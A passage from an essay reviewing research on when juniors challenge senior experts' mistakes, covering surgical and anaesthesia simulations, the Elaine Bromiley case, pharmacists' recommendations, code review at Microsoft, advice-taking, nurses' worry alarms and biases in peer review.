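If people keep quiet because of a senior doctor, that doctor might be able to get them to speak up by behaving differently. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports a large effect. The researchers first taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it in keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 of the students, chosen at random, with remarks such as "Your opinion is important," and discouraged the other 27 with remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later in the operation,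 the surgeon told each student to cut without burning first.

The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. The two groups did not differ significantly in personality, level of training or sex. No group had a neutral surgeon, so the experiment can't separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of being told to save questions.

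In two experiments, anaesthesia trainees spoke up much less. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), an actor playing a senior anaesthetist ordered a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood under any circumstances. Some trainees worked in a team with a strict hierarchy, and others in a more equal one. In both kinds of team, most trainees complied, and most did not question the order. In interviews afterwards, one resident who had hung up the bag of blood said that he had not really given it, because somebody else had made the decision.

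It is debatable whether the order was clearly wrong. In *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, a letter to the journal that published the experiment, Dolenska (2013) argued that the order could have been legal under British law unless the notes contained a valid written refusal covering life-threatening situations. A second letter, by Daniel Nethercott, pointed out that doctors disagree about the ethics of letting such a patient die, and described a real case in which colleagues argued about it during the operation and for some time afterwards. Sydor's team had cited legal precedent for their view. Even so, some trainees may have thought they were saving a life, in which case their compliance is weak evidence that they feared the senior doctor.

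The second experiment avoided this problem by using decisions that were medically wrong. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put 34 trainees in a simulated emergency in which the patient's airway was in danger. An actor played a consultant, either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive, and gave each trainee four chances to challenge a bad decision. The researchers scored the challenges from 1 (saying nothing) to 6 (trying to take over the case), with questions and suggestions in the lower part of the scale. The trainees' median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06).

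This result is only weak evidence that the consultant's manner makes no difference. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a small sample, and the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment with surgeons. The spread of scores in *Power and conflict* also suggests that the two experiments disagree less than they seem to. At least one trainee with the strict consultant never said anything, while everyone with the friendly consultant spoke up at least once (the lowest of their best scores was 2.5). If Friedman's team had counted anyone who raised a question, as the researchers did with the students, most trainees in both groups would have passed, though they rarely pressed the point.

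The error in the surgical experiment was also much easier to be sure about. The students had just learned one rule, and the surgeon broke it. The anaesthesia trainees had to judge a senior's decisions during an emergency, after years of evidence that seniors know more than they do. A friendly manner can help people mention what they have noticed, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't recognized the error, and it may not be enough for someone who only half believes there is one.

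The surgeon also explicitly encouraged or discouraged questions, whereas Sydor's and Friedman's teams varied the general atmosphere, and a pleasant consultant does not necessarily want to hear objections. Medical students may also have less to lose than trainees who expect to work with the senior for years, though no experiment has compared the two. Together, the results suggest that explicitly inviting questions makes people more likely to say something. There is much less evidence that it makes them persist after a senior has dismissed their first remark.

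Experience seems to help trainees persist in a challenge. In Sydor's experiment, final-year trainees made stronger challenges than second-year trainees. Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, tested British anaesthetists with one or two years of training. These juniors challenged a consultant's scripted error effectively, and those with two years did so faster and better. Neither result shows whether the more experienced trainees were braver or recognized the problem sooner.

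Being busy may matter less than expected. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) had students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine assist a doctor who kept trying to insert a breathing tube as the patient's condition became dangerous. For some students, an actor playing the patient's distraught sister asked questions and demanded attention. The respiratory therapy students were more likely to challenge the doctor when she was present, although the researchers had expected the distraction to make students more obedient. Her distress may have reminded them how much was at stake.

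### Training people to challenge

Most hospitals that want staff to speak up try to train them. Trainers often teach "advocacy and inquiry", in which the junior states a concern and then asks for the senior's view. In the German simulation, for example, a nurse could have said that the patient's potassium was 6.4 and asked whether a different muscle relaxant would be safer. Under another method, the two-challenge rule, staff raise a concern twice and bring in somebody else if they still have no satisfactory answer.

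May Pian-Smith and colleagues in Boston reported in 2009 that anaesthesia residents challenged superiors more often and more effectively after instructors taught them the two-challenge rule in a discussion. But the study compared the same residents before and after the lesson. By the second test, they had practised once and knew that a simulated colleague might make a deliberate mistake, so they might have improved somewhat without learning the rule.

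*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with residents who received only general teamwork training. Those with the specific training did better in a simulated anaesthetic emergency. Since both groups had a lesson, the difference probably did not come just from receiving attention or being reminded that communication matters. However, residents who had been taught to challenge supervisors could also guess what the next scenario was likely to test.

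*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), by Raemer and colleagues, describes a larger trial in which a workshop on speaking up had no clear effect. The 71 participants, all practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, took the same 50-minute workshop but were randomly assigned to take it before or after a simulated case. In the case, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist each did something that called for an objection. The 35 people who had already taken the workshop were not statistically significantly more likely to speak up in any of the three situations than the 36 who had not.

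| Trial | People trained | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith (2009) | Anaesthesia residents | The same people before the lesson | Improved |
| Friedman (2017) | Anaesthesia residents | Residents with general teamwork training | Improved |
| Raemer (2016) | Practising anaesthetists | Colleagues who had not yet taken the workshop | No detectable difference |

The most obvious difference is who took part. Residents are still learning how to talk to seniors and may never have heard a good phrase for disagreeing with one. Practising anaesthetists have had years to settle into their habits, and several of the obstacles they described had nothing to do with a lack of words. Those in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* most often mentioned uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about other people on the team, familiarity with the person,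 respect for experience, and fear of the consequences. They also said it helped to have a formula, to be certain about the consequences of speaking up, to get a second opinion, and to be familiar with the person, so familiarity can make an objection either easier or harder.

These anaesthetists were also at most slightly less expert than the colleague they had to challenge, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary reluctance to confront people than about the authority gradient. The workshop's failure is still discouraging, because the researchers tested people soon afterwards, when any effect should have been strongest.

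Violato and colleagues tested a writing exercise as a simpler alternative to a workshop. Some students wrote about the harm a patient could suffer if a student followed a wrong instruction, and about what they would do to prevent it. The researchers hoped that these students would then see themselves as people who speak up, and act that way. Other students wrote about a neutral subject, such as a favourite summer holiday. The exercise made no significant difference to how many students challenged the doctor. All the students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, which may have reduced the effect the exercise could have.

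More recent programmes use virtual reality so that nurses can rehearse confrontations repeatedly without actors. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* describes a test of one such programme with newly qualified nurses. The test was quasi-experimental, meaning that nurses were not randomly assigned to the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. The same paper summarizes research on nurses in East Asia, who often prefer filing a formal report to confronting a doctor. A report may prevent later errors, but it usually comes too late to help the current patient.

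The trials offer some support for teaching residents exactly how to challenge a senior doctor, but little for expecting a single workshop to change how established doctors behave. They tested people in simulators, mostly soon after the training. As with the training of *BMJ* reviewers, some of the improvement may only be that people became more willing to object.

### How concerns turn into questions and hints

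Even people who decide to speak often word their concern so mildly that the senior can miss it. St.Pierre and colleagues describe a nurse who answers the order for succinylcholine by repeating the drug's name as a question. The nurse may mean that the drug could kill this patient, but the senior may think the nurse didn't hear the order properly. "Do you really want metoprolol?" is only a little clearer, because it could mean that the speaker doesn't understand the treatment or would prefer a similar drug. Neither question mentions the potassium or blood pressure that the senior has overlooked.

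The eight residents in Garber's study faced a supervisor who refused to act on an abnormal fetal heart rate that called for an urgent caesarean. Garber and colleagues found three responses in the residents' accounts. Some reported the facts and left the decision to the supervisor. Others selected and emphasized facts that might lead the supervisor to change course without feeling contradicted, and one deliberately avoided explicit phrases such as "this baby might die". A few were ready to argue openly for the operation or begin preparing for it, and they looked for support from nurses or other doctors.

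Residents who had only reported the facts could feel that they had done their duty, since the supervisor was now responsible. Some who had tried and failed to persuade the supervisor told themselves that the delay probably made no difference. The accounts come from eight people in one training programme, so they can't show how common each approach is. But they explain how a resident can notice a danger, mention it and still leave the supervisor unaware that anyone disagrees.

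Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) partly defend hints in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*. They ran 13 simulations of an obstetric emergency with 39 participants at a Canadian hospital. In each, an obstetrician deliberately made five errors of judgement or professional conduct. The residents, midwives, nurses and family doctors seldom challenged the obstetrician directly. Instead they said they felt unsure and asked for help, presented an objection as a question for their own learning, or stated a fact, such as how long the baby's heart rate had been low. Some said nothing and prepared the equipment they thought the obstetrician should be asking for.

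Both the seniors and their teams said they preferred this indirect approach. Unlike most patients in studies of speaking up, a woman in labour is awake, and an open argument may frighten her or make her lose confidence in the people treating her. Some residents would consider a direct challenge only if they thought the patient might die. A nurse who says "the heart rate's been down at 60 for 3 min now" gives the doctor the crucial fact without accusing anyone. This is just as polite as repeating the name of a drug, but much more useful.

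However, the obstetricians praised hints after they had learned what the hints meant. During the simulation, many were surprised that nobody was challenging them, and they recognized the indirect remarks as challenges only in the discussion afterwards. Concentrating on playing a part may have made them less attentive than usual, but a doctor in a real emergency is also busy, and is most likely to need correcting when tired or distracted. One nurse described a real case in which she tried to convey her concern without upsetting an anxious patient, and the team did not notice.

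In the German simulation, the seniors had instructions to ignore hints, so it can't show how often a hint works on a real ward, where a colleague who knows the speaker well may understand a raised eyebrow. Taylor and colleagues want hospitals to teach senior doctors to listen for indirect challenges instead of only telling juniors to be braver, and *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* also recommends training both sides together. Neither paper tested whether such training works. Until someone does, the safer compromise is to stay polite but name the specific danger, because a senior who has misread the situation may not be able to guess it.

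## Whether the expert acts on the objection

Even when a reviewer clearly names a danger, the expert usually still makes the decision. They may fail to take in the warning, consider it and disagree, or leave it for someone else.

### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into a British clinic for a routine sinus operation. After she was anaesthetised, the mask that should have kept her airway open would not fit. Within four minutes her blood oxygen had fallen to 40%, below the critical level of 90%. Two consultant anaesthetists and a surgeon tried to pass a tube down her throat. By the tenth minute it was clear that they could not insert the tube or get air into her lungs any other way. Under the guidelines for this emergency, doctors should stop trying and cut into the windpipe from the front of the neck. The three doctors kept trying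 to insert the tube for another 15 minutes. She died 13 days later without waking up.

Her husband, Martin, is an airline pilot and was used to independent investigations after accidents. At his request, the clinic commissioned a review from Michael Harmer, a professor of anaesthesia. Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, concluded that these doctors could very easily have made a surgical airway. The theatre staff had the equipment ready, and when Harmer interviewed them, all seemed surprised that the doctors had not used it. He could not say for certain that a surgical airway would have saved her.

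Two of the best-known details come from a timeline Martin Bromiley later compiled, partly from inquest evidence. One nurse announced that the equipment for a surgical airway was available, and the doctors ignored her. Another arranged an intensive care bed but cancelled it after seeing how the consultants reacted. According to Leslie (2014), in *How mistakes can save lives*, she said they looked at her as if she was overreacting.

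LITFL's *Lessons from the Bromiley Case*, a teaching page for doctors, concludes that seniors should listen to the whole team. But there is no record of anyone telling the doctors to cut into the patient's airway. Martin Bromiley, in *HindSight* magazine (2017), quotes the inquest as finding that the staff "didn't know how to broach the subject". The doctors missed two strong hints, but nobody knows whether they would also have ignored a direct request.

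They may not have noticed the hints. Harmer wrote that they seemed oblivious to the passing of time, and Martin Bromiley thinks that under such stress they may not have realised the nurse was there. Leslie compares them to the crew of United Airlines Flight 173, who circled Portland in 1978 while they investigated a possible fault in the landing gear, which was in fact down. The flight engineer warned the captain that another 15 minutes would leave them low on fuel, but the captain carried on until the engines stopped, and ten people died.

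### How often doctors accept pharmacists' recommendations

Pharmacists often record their recommendations and the doctors' responses, so researchers can count how many recommendations the doctors accept. *Medication Reconciliation of Patients by Pharmacist at the Time of Admission* reports an acceptance rate of about 82% on kidney wards and cites a systematic review of 39 articles in which rates ranged from 42% to 94.5%.

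Some hospitals fall outside that range. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, a study of large Chinese hospitals, found that 95.8% of 1,287 recommendations were accepted, though only 85.4% were fully carried out. In *Clinical pharmacists and drug-related problem management in a South African hospital*, doctors accepted 22.7% of recommendations. They accepted none of the 33 requests to correct a prescription error, which usually meant filling in a missing detail such as the dose or start date. Anyone can verify such errors in seconds, so doctors do not always act on an objection even when it is easy to check.

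Experts seem more likely to act on an objection from someone they have more contact with. In *Acceptance Factors for In-Hospital Pharmacist Interventions in Daily Practice*, doctors at a French hospital accepted 89% of recommendations from pharmacists working on the wards and 71% of those from pharmacists in the central pharmacy. *Physicians’ acceptance of pharmacists’ interventions in daily hospital practice* reports that doctors also accepted 71% of the 841 recommendations that Dutch hospital pharmacists made by telephone.

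Doctors outside the hospital accepted written advice less often. In *Assessment of drug-related problems at the emergency department in older patients*, hospital doctors accepted the recommendations for 93 of 169 frail patients (55%). When the advice was sent in a discharge letter, the patients' own doctors accepted it for 15 of 47 (32%). *Drug-Related Problems and Sick Day Management Considerations for Medications* examined 393 pharmacists' reports on residents of Australian care homes. Only 41 included a reply from the family doctor. Those replies addressed 123 recommendations, and the doctors accepted 49 of them (40%). Some of the doctors who didn't reply may still have changed a prescription.

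None of these researchers assigned the method of contact at random. A pharmacist on the ward can see the patient and talk to the nurses, so their recommendations may simply be better. Acceptance of ward pharmacists' advice at the French hospital also varied by type of ward, from 98% in haematology to 67% in geriatrics.

Doctors sometimes have good reasons for refusing. In the Chinese study, 23 of the 41 refusals came from doctors who disagreed with the objection, including one who put a patient's quality of life ahead of a guideline. But some doctors on the kidney wards refused for reasons that had nothing to do with whether the objection was valid. They were not directly in charge of the patient, or they didn't want to change what a colleague had prescribed earlier.

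Acceptance rates don't show how many valid recommendations doctors reject, because few researchers check independently which recommendations were right. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are valid and doctors accept 80 of the 100. They rejected 10 valid recommendations (11%) if they also rejected all 10 mistaken ones, and 20 (22%) if they accepted all the mistaken ones.

### Which comments programmers use

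Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, studied the same step in code review at Microsoft. They asked seven developers to rate comments they had received on their own code. They used these ratings, and 844 comments they classified themselves, to build a program that recognises useful comments. The program relied most on whether the code's author later made a change within one line of the comment. It rated 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five projects as useful.

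When someone reviewed a file for the first time, only 32% to 37% of their comments were useful. For people who had reviewed the file before, the figure was 65% to 71%, and it levelled off at between 70% and 80% after about five reviews. Having edited the file before made less difference, as did time at the company:

| Project | Useful comments: never edited the file | Had edited it | New employees | After a year at Microsoft |
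|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% | No steady trend | No steady trend |

As in the Chromium OS records, familiarity with the code seems to matter more than seniority. A new employee who has reviewed a file several times may well get more comments accepted than a veteran who has never opened it.

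But "useful" here mostly means that the author did something in response to the comment. If an author wrongly dismissed a correct warning, the program would probably have classified it as not useful. The low figure for first-time reviewers could come from worse comments, authors taking newcomers less seriously, or both. Bosu and colleagues favour the first explanation, since newcomers don't know the design and so report false problems. Newcomers also ask questions to understand the code, which developers rated as not useful even when the answer helped the reviewer.

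A comment's tone may also affect whether the expert acts on it. About 79% of comments with a neutral or slightly negative tone were useful, compared with 57% of those with an extremely negative tone. However, a program classified the tone, and harsh comments may have been about different issues, so this is only weak evidence that polite comments are more likely to get code changed.

### How much weight people give to advice

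Laboratory experiments can separate the quality of advice from people's willingness to take it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. Researchers measure the effect as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

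In experiments where people revise an estimate after hearing someone else's, they typically move about a third of the way towards the advice. For example, someone who first guesses 1850, hears 1880 and settles on 1860 has given the advice a weight of 10/30, or 33%. Splitting the difference would give it a weight of 50%. Yaniv and Kleinberger call this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

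Whether a third is too little depends on how good the adviser is. If the two people's errors are independent and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the adviser a weight of

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the person's own errors and *a* that of the adviser's (strictly, their standard deviations). With equally good advisers the best weight is 50%, so a third is too low. If the adviser's errors are one and a half times as large, the best weight is 31%, and if they are twice as large, it is 20%. A discount that is a mistake between equals can thus be about right for an expert listening to a junior.

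Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people gave more weight to advisers with more experience of the task. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations formed quickly and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. A junior reviewer whose first objection is a false alarm may therefore find it harder to get later objections taken seriously.

In a later study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that everyone gave less weight to advice further from their first opinion. Both are often sensible, since a very different estimate is usually a bad one. But when an expert has made a serious mistake, correct advice will be far from the expert's opinion.

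In these experiments, people estimated quantities, with little at stake and no boss present. Many decisions at work, unlike these estimates, are all or nothing. Someone estimating a date can move a third of the way toward the advice and end up somewhat closer to the truth, but a surgeon has to either operate or not. If a junior's opinion lowers the surgeon's confidence from 95% to 70%, the surgeon's decision will probably stay the same.

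### Why sensible discounting loses good warnings

In a hypothetical example, a physician writes 1,000 drug orders, 20 of which are wrong. A nurse queries 60% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones, making 12 valid queries and 49 mistaken ones. The physician learns from experience that about four out of five queries are mistaken. If the physician always keeps the original order, they will be right about 49 of the 61 queried orders, but the 12 errors the nurse caught will go uncorrected.

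The nurse can't easily fix this by being more careful. Even if the nurse raised half as many false alarms, two thirds of the queries would still be mistaken.

The physician can, however, doubt a query and still look at the order again. That would take 61 checks to find 12 errors, or about five checks for each one. Checking is worthwhile whenever

chance that the objection is right × harm avoided > cost of checking

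so if an uncorrected error does as much harm as 100 checks cost, it pays to check any objection with more than a 1% chance of being right. This assumes that the physician will recognise the error on a second look. Someone who repeats the same reasoning may only become more confident, so the nurse should point to a fact that the physician can verify, such as the patient's potassium level. The value of that fact doesn't depend on who mentions it.

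Checking an objection has a bigger downside in an emergency because it takes attention away from the patient. But *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which nurses were more likely to speak up if seniors had responded well to them before. An expert who brushes off mistaken objections may therefore hear fewer valid ones later.

### Arrangements that don't need the expert's agreement

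Some organizations let reviewers stop the work. A nurse who refuses to give an overdose, as most did in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, protects the patient without persuading the doctor. Code review can work similarly. At Microsoft, authors add a change to the shared code after enough reviewers have signed off, although each team decides how many are enough and authors don't have to resolve every comment. The drawback is that mistaken objections also stop the work.

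A right to stop the expert is most useful when they are about to do something harmful. It would have done little for Elaine Bromiley, because the danger was that her doctors were failing to make a surgical airway. Stopping their attempts to insert a tube would have helped only if somebody had then made one.

Another option is to refer the disagreement to a third person, who has no first opinion to defend. At journals, the editor routinely decides whether a referee's objection matters. The two-challenge rule also calls for a third person when a senior twice fails to give a satisfactory answer. But the third person has to judge the case independently. A second anaesthetist and the surgeon came to help with Elaine Bromiley, but they joined the effort to insert the tube.

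Many hospitals let staff call an emergency team when a patient is getting worse. *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports a trial of such teams in 23 Australian hospitals. In the hospitals randomly chosen to introduce a team, staff could call it if a patient met set criteria, such as an abnormal pulse, or if they were simply worried. They made many more emergency calls than staff in the other hospitals, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was not significantly lower. Staff often failed to call the team even when a patient met the criteria.

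An organization can also require the expert to answer objections in writing. The expert can still reject an objection but can't overlook it, and others can later read the reasons. The care-home reports suggest that doctors seldom reply unless they have to. But that study did not test compulsory replies, and busy experts might answer with a stock phrase.

In an emergency there is no time for letters, so people have to agree beforehand on what should make them change course. Harmer recommended displaying the airway guidelines and having one person keep records and call out the time elapsed. The timekeeper can then tell a consultant that ten minutes have gone by without having to say that the treatment is wrong. The obstetricians interviewed by Pack and colleagues thought that seniors should reason aloud and admit uncertainty. A consultant could combine these ideas by announcing at the start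 how many attempts to make before cutting, so everyone in the room would know when to speak. Neither Harmer nor Pack and colleagues tested whether this would work.

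## False alarms and errors that reviewers introduce

Experts who act on reviewers' comments will sometimes act on mistaken ones. Reviewers can do harm in four ways: they can object to sound work, ask for a change that makes the work worse, let something irrelevant influence their judgement, or take up time and attention needed for better checks. Inexperience could plausibly worsen all four problems, but there is much evidence of this only for the first.

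### Nurses who call for help because they are worried

Less experienced reviewers seem to object to sound work more often. In Chauvin's study, novices wrongly flagged more adequate items in trial reports than the journals' referees did, and programmers at Microsoft used fewer comments from reviewers new to a file. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the novices had a checklist and the programmers may have dismissed some good comments. Hospitals provide a better comparison, because nurses with different amounts of experience make the same kind of judgement about similar patients.

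A nurse's worry can be reason enough to call a hospital's emergency team. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what prompts such worry. They found 37 signs, including slightly paler skin, restlessness and a patient's own feeling that something was wrong, and some nurses could give no reason. The worry can come before any change in pulse or blood pressure, which makes it valuable but also means that a doctor often can't confirm it from the chart.

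In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four units of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. The researchers counted a score of 3 or 4 as an alarm, or a 2 if the nurse also asked a clinician to come to the bedside. The nurses raised 492 alarms over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). Three reviewers who didn't know the scores then read the records. For 380 of the alarms (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit.

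The other 112 alarms, nearly one in four, were mistaken, but this was a false alarm rate of only about 0.4% across the shifts without a confirmed deterioration. The reviewers read only the cases where a nurse had raised an alarm, so nobody knows how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

When first-year nurses raised an alarm, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for more experienced nurses. Some of this difference may be due to the patients. If the hospital gives newcomers more stable patients, a smaller share of their alarms will be right even if their judgement is just as good. The practical difference is small either way. Responding to first-year nurses takes about 1.5 visits for each confirmed deterioration, compared with about 1.3 for the others.

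### When a false alarm is worth its price

The nurses look much less accurate if only a transfer to intensive care counts as a correct alarm. After a score of 3 or 4, only 2.6% of patients per day were transferred, compared with 0.15% of all patients, so about 97% of these strong worries would count as false alarms. But transfers are a poor test of accuracy, because a nurse may prevent one by getting help early or cause one by sounding very worried. *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* (Sørensen and Petersen, 2015) reports that 32% of emergency team calls at a Copenhagen hospital led to intensive care, but this includes calls made for any reason, not only worry.

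Hospitals can tolerate so many false alarms because a bedside visit takes little effort and a missed deterioration can kill. Romero-Brufau's team note that 20–30% of hospital patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure die, and that delay makes death more likely. Staff often delay. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how staff call emergency teams, describes a Brazilian study in which staff called late for 21% of 1,148 patients. Physicians delayed more often than nurses (29% and 18%). In an Australian study in the same review, staff failed to call the team for 10 of 23 unstable patients, although about three quarters of those interviewed had been quite or very concerned.

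How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how common the danger is. At the Mayo Clinic, a score of 3 or 4 had a detection rate for transfers to intensive care 17.8 times its false alarm rate. If *p* is the share of patients who will need intensive care within a day, the chance that a strong worry comes before a transfer is

17.8*p* / (17.8*p* + 1 − *p*)

The table applies this to three wards, assuming that the nurses judge equally well on each and that a doctor's visit takes 15 minutes.

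| Patients who will need intensive care within a day | Strong worries followed by a transfer | Visits for each transfer | Doctor's time for each transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in 1,000 | 21% | 5 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1.5 in 1,000 (the Mayo Clinic's rate) | 2.6% | 38 | Nearly 10 hours |
| 0.15 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 375 | 94 hours |

It is reasonable to spend ten hours of a doctor's time to reach one patient in serious danger, even if only some of these visits change what happens. Ninety-four hours may be too many, because sicker patients elsewhere need the same doctor. The nurses are equally accurate in all three rows, so a hospital can't use accuracy alone to decide whether to act on their worries.

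The worry criterion has also not been shown to save lives, and Douw and colleagues found it unclear whether patients do better in hospitals that use it. When a nurse's worry rose to the maximum during a shift at the Mayo Clinic, the nurse called 98% of the time, but a clinician came to the bedside only 43% of the time.

### Requests that make a paper worse

A visit to a stable patient usually does the patient no harm, but other mistaken objections do damage because the expert acts on them. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports and judged whether the changes reviewers had asked for helped or harmed the reporting. The reports came from journals that publish every version of a paper alongside the reviewers' comments.

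| Subject of the request (number of papers) | Helpful, author complied | Helpful, author did not | Harmful, author complied | Harmful, author did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization and blinding | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample size | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Definition of outcomes | 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Results for outcomes | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additional analyses | 4 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Conclusion | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
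| Conclusion in the abstract | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 117 | 16 | 26 | 2 |

Most of the requests were helpful. Reviewers often persuaded authors to explain how they had assigned patients or to tone down conclusions that went beyond the results. But authors complied with 26 of the 28 harmful requests (93%) and 117 of the 133 helpful ones (88%), so they hardly filtered out the bad advice. Hopewell and colleagues presume that authors gave in to improve their chances of publication. Unlike a doctor, who can keep a prescription after deciding that a pharmacist is mistaken, an author who refuses a reviewer's request may fear rejection.

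More than half of the harmful changes were extra analyses, such as testing whether the treatment worked better in older patients. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers run ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Readers can allow for this if they know the analysis was unplanned, but these authors didn't tell them.

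Authors were to blame for some of the bad changes. When reviewers asked for a justification of the sample size, two sets of authors deleted the calculation, and two others added one after the fact without admitting it. Some authors exaggerated their conclusions when asked to revise them. Hopewell's team saw only papers that the journals eventually published, so they can't say what reviewers asked of authors whose papers were rejected.

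The researchers didn't know the reviewers' backgrounds, so this study can't show whether less expert reviewers make more harmful requests. Clinicians with little training in trial methods might be especially likely to ask for a subgroup analysis, since they naturally wonder which patients benefit most, but many senior clinicians also lack that training. Hopewell and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that an average reviewer has both the clinical and the methodological expertise to do the whole job well.

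### Knowing that a paper was rejected before

Reviewers' expectations can also change their verdict on a paper. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment during the trial they used to select novice reviewers for the ICML conference. Without telling the candidates, they randomly varied a short checklist on the first page of each paper. For 65 of the 133 candidates analyzed, the checklist included a line indicating that NeurIPS had rejected the paper. The other 68 reviewed the same 19 papers without that line.

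Candidates who saw it gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also marked the papers down for quality, clarity and significance, but not detectably for originality, and they were just as confident in their reviews. A gap of this size can matter. At ICML in 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33, and one of three reviewers can make that difference by changing a score by one point. The higher-scoring papers may also have been better, so the scores need not explain the whole difference in acceptance.

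A conference asks for several reviews to get independent opinions, and a reviewer who defers to an earlier rejection partly repeats it. It is reasonable to think less of a paper that other reviewers have rejected, but that rejection may have been largely luck, given how often two committees disagree about the same paper.

The experiment included no senior reviewers, so it can't show whether novices are more susceptible. Novices may have more reason to defer, since they could assume that the people who rejected the paper knew better. But experienced people defer too. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, summarised by Stelmakh's team, medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw randomly generated scores presented as coming from other reviewers. The faculty changed 47% of their own scores, almost always towards the random ones.

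### Finding fewer errors in good news

Expectations also affect how many errors reviewers find. In a 2010 trial summarised by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent an invented clinical trial report to referees at two orthopaedic journals. One version reported that the treatment worked, and the other reported no difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including five subtle errors the researchers had planted, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

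The 210 referees who replied found about half as many of the planted errors in the positive version as in the version with no difference, an average of 0.41 (8%) compared with 0.85 (17%). They also gave the positive version's methods section a higher mark, although the text was identical in both. And 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other.

These were the journals' regular referees, so this bias is evidently common among qualified people, though nobody compared junior and senior referees. Some outsiders may even be less biased, if they have no stake in whether the treatment works. Emerson's team didn't test that, and outsiders might favor positive results just as much.

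The trial also suggests another explanation for the resubmission experiment's result. Candidates who knew of the earlier rejection may have read more critically and noticed more real flaws, as referees did with the disappointing result. The lower scores they gave would then be partly justified, and the other candidates' scores too high. Stelmakh and colleagues compared scores but did not count errors, so either explanation is possible.

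### Whether junior referees are harsher

Review scores from large conferences show little sign that junior referees are too critical. Many researchers believe they are, perhaps because junior referees want to prove themselves, but much of the support for this is anecdotal. At NeurIPS in 2016, about a third of the reviewers were recruited from people who had submitted papers, and 70% of these were PhD students. Their overall scores did not differ significantly from those of the reviewers the organizers had chosen, although they were slightly harsher about clarity.

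Junior reviewers were more lenient at ICML in 2020. Stelmakh and colleagues compared volunteer reviewers, most of them early in their careers, with the generally more senior reviewers whom the organizers had invited. The volunteers' first scores averaged 3.35 out of 6, compared with 3.21 for the invited reviewers. The difference is small but too consistent over some 15,000 reviews to be chance. The conference didn't assign papers at random, so the volunteers may have received slightly better ones. Junior reviewers may also be harsh in their comments rather than their scores, which wouldn't show up in either comparison.

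Lenient reviewers may be missing errors. Specialists in the medical school's grant competition gave lower scores than outsiders, possibly because they noticed more problems, and the volunteers at ICML may have been generous because they noticed fewer. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 experiments on peer review, adds that qualified reviewers often disagree because they know about different aspects of a paper. A low score from one reviewer is therefore not necessarily a false alarm.

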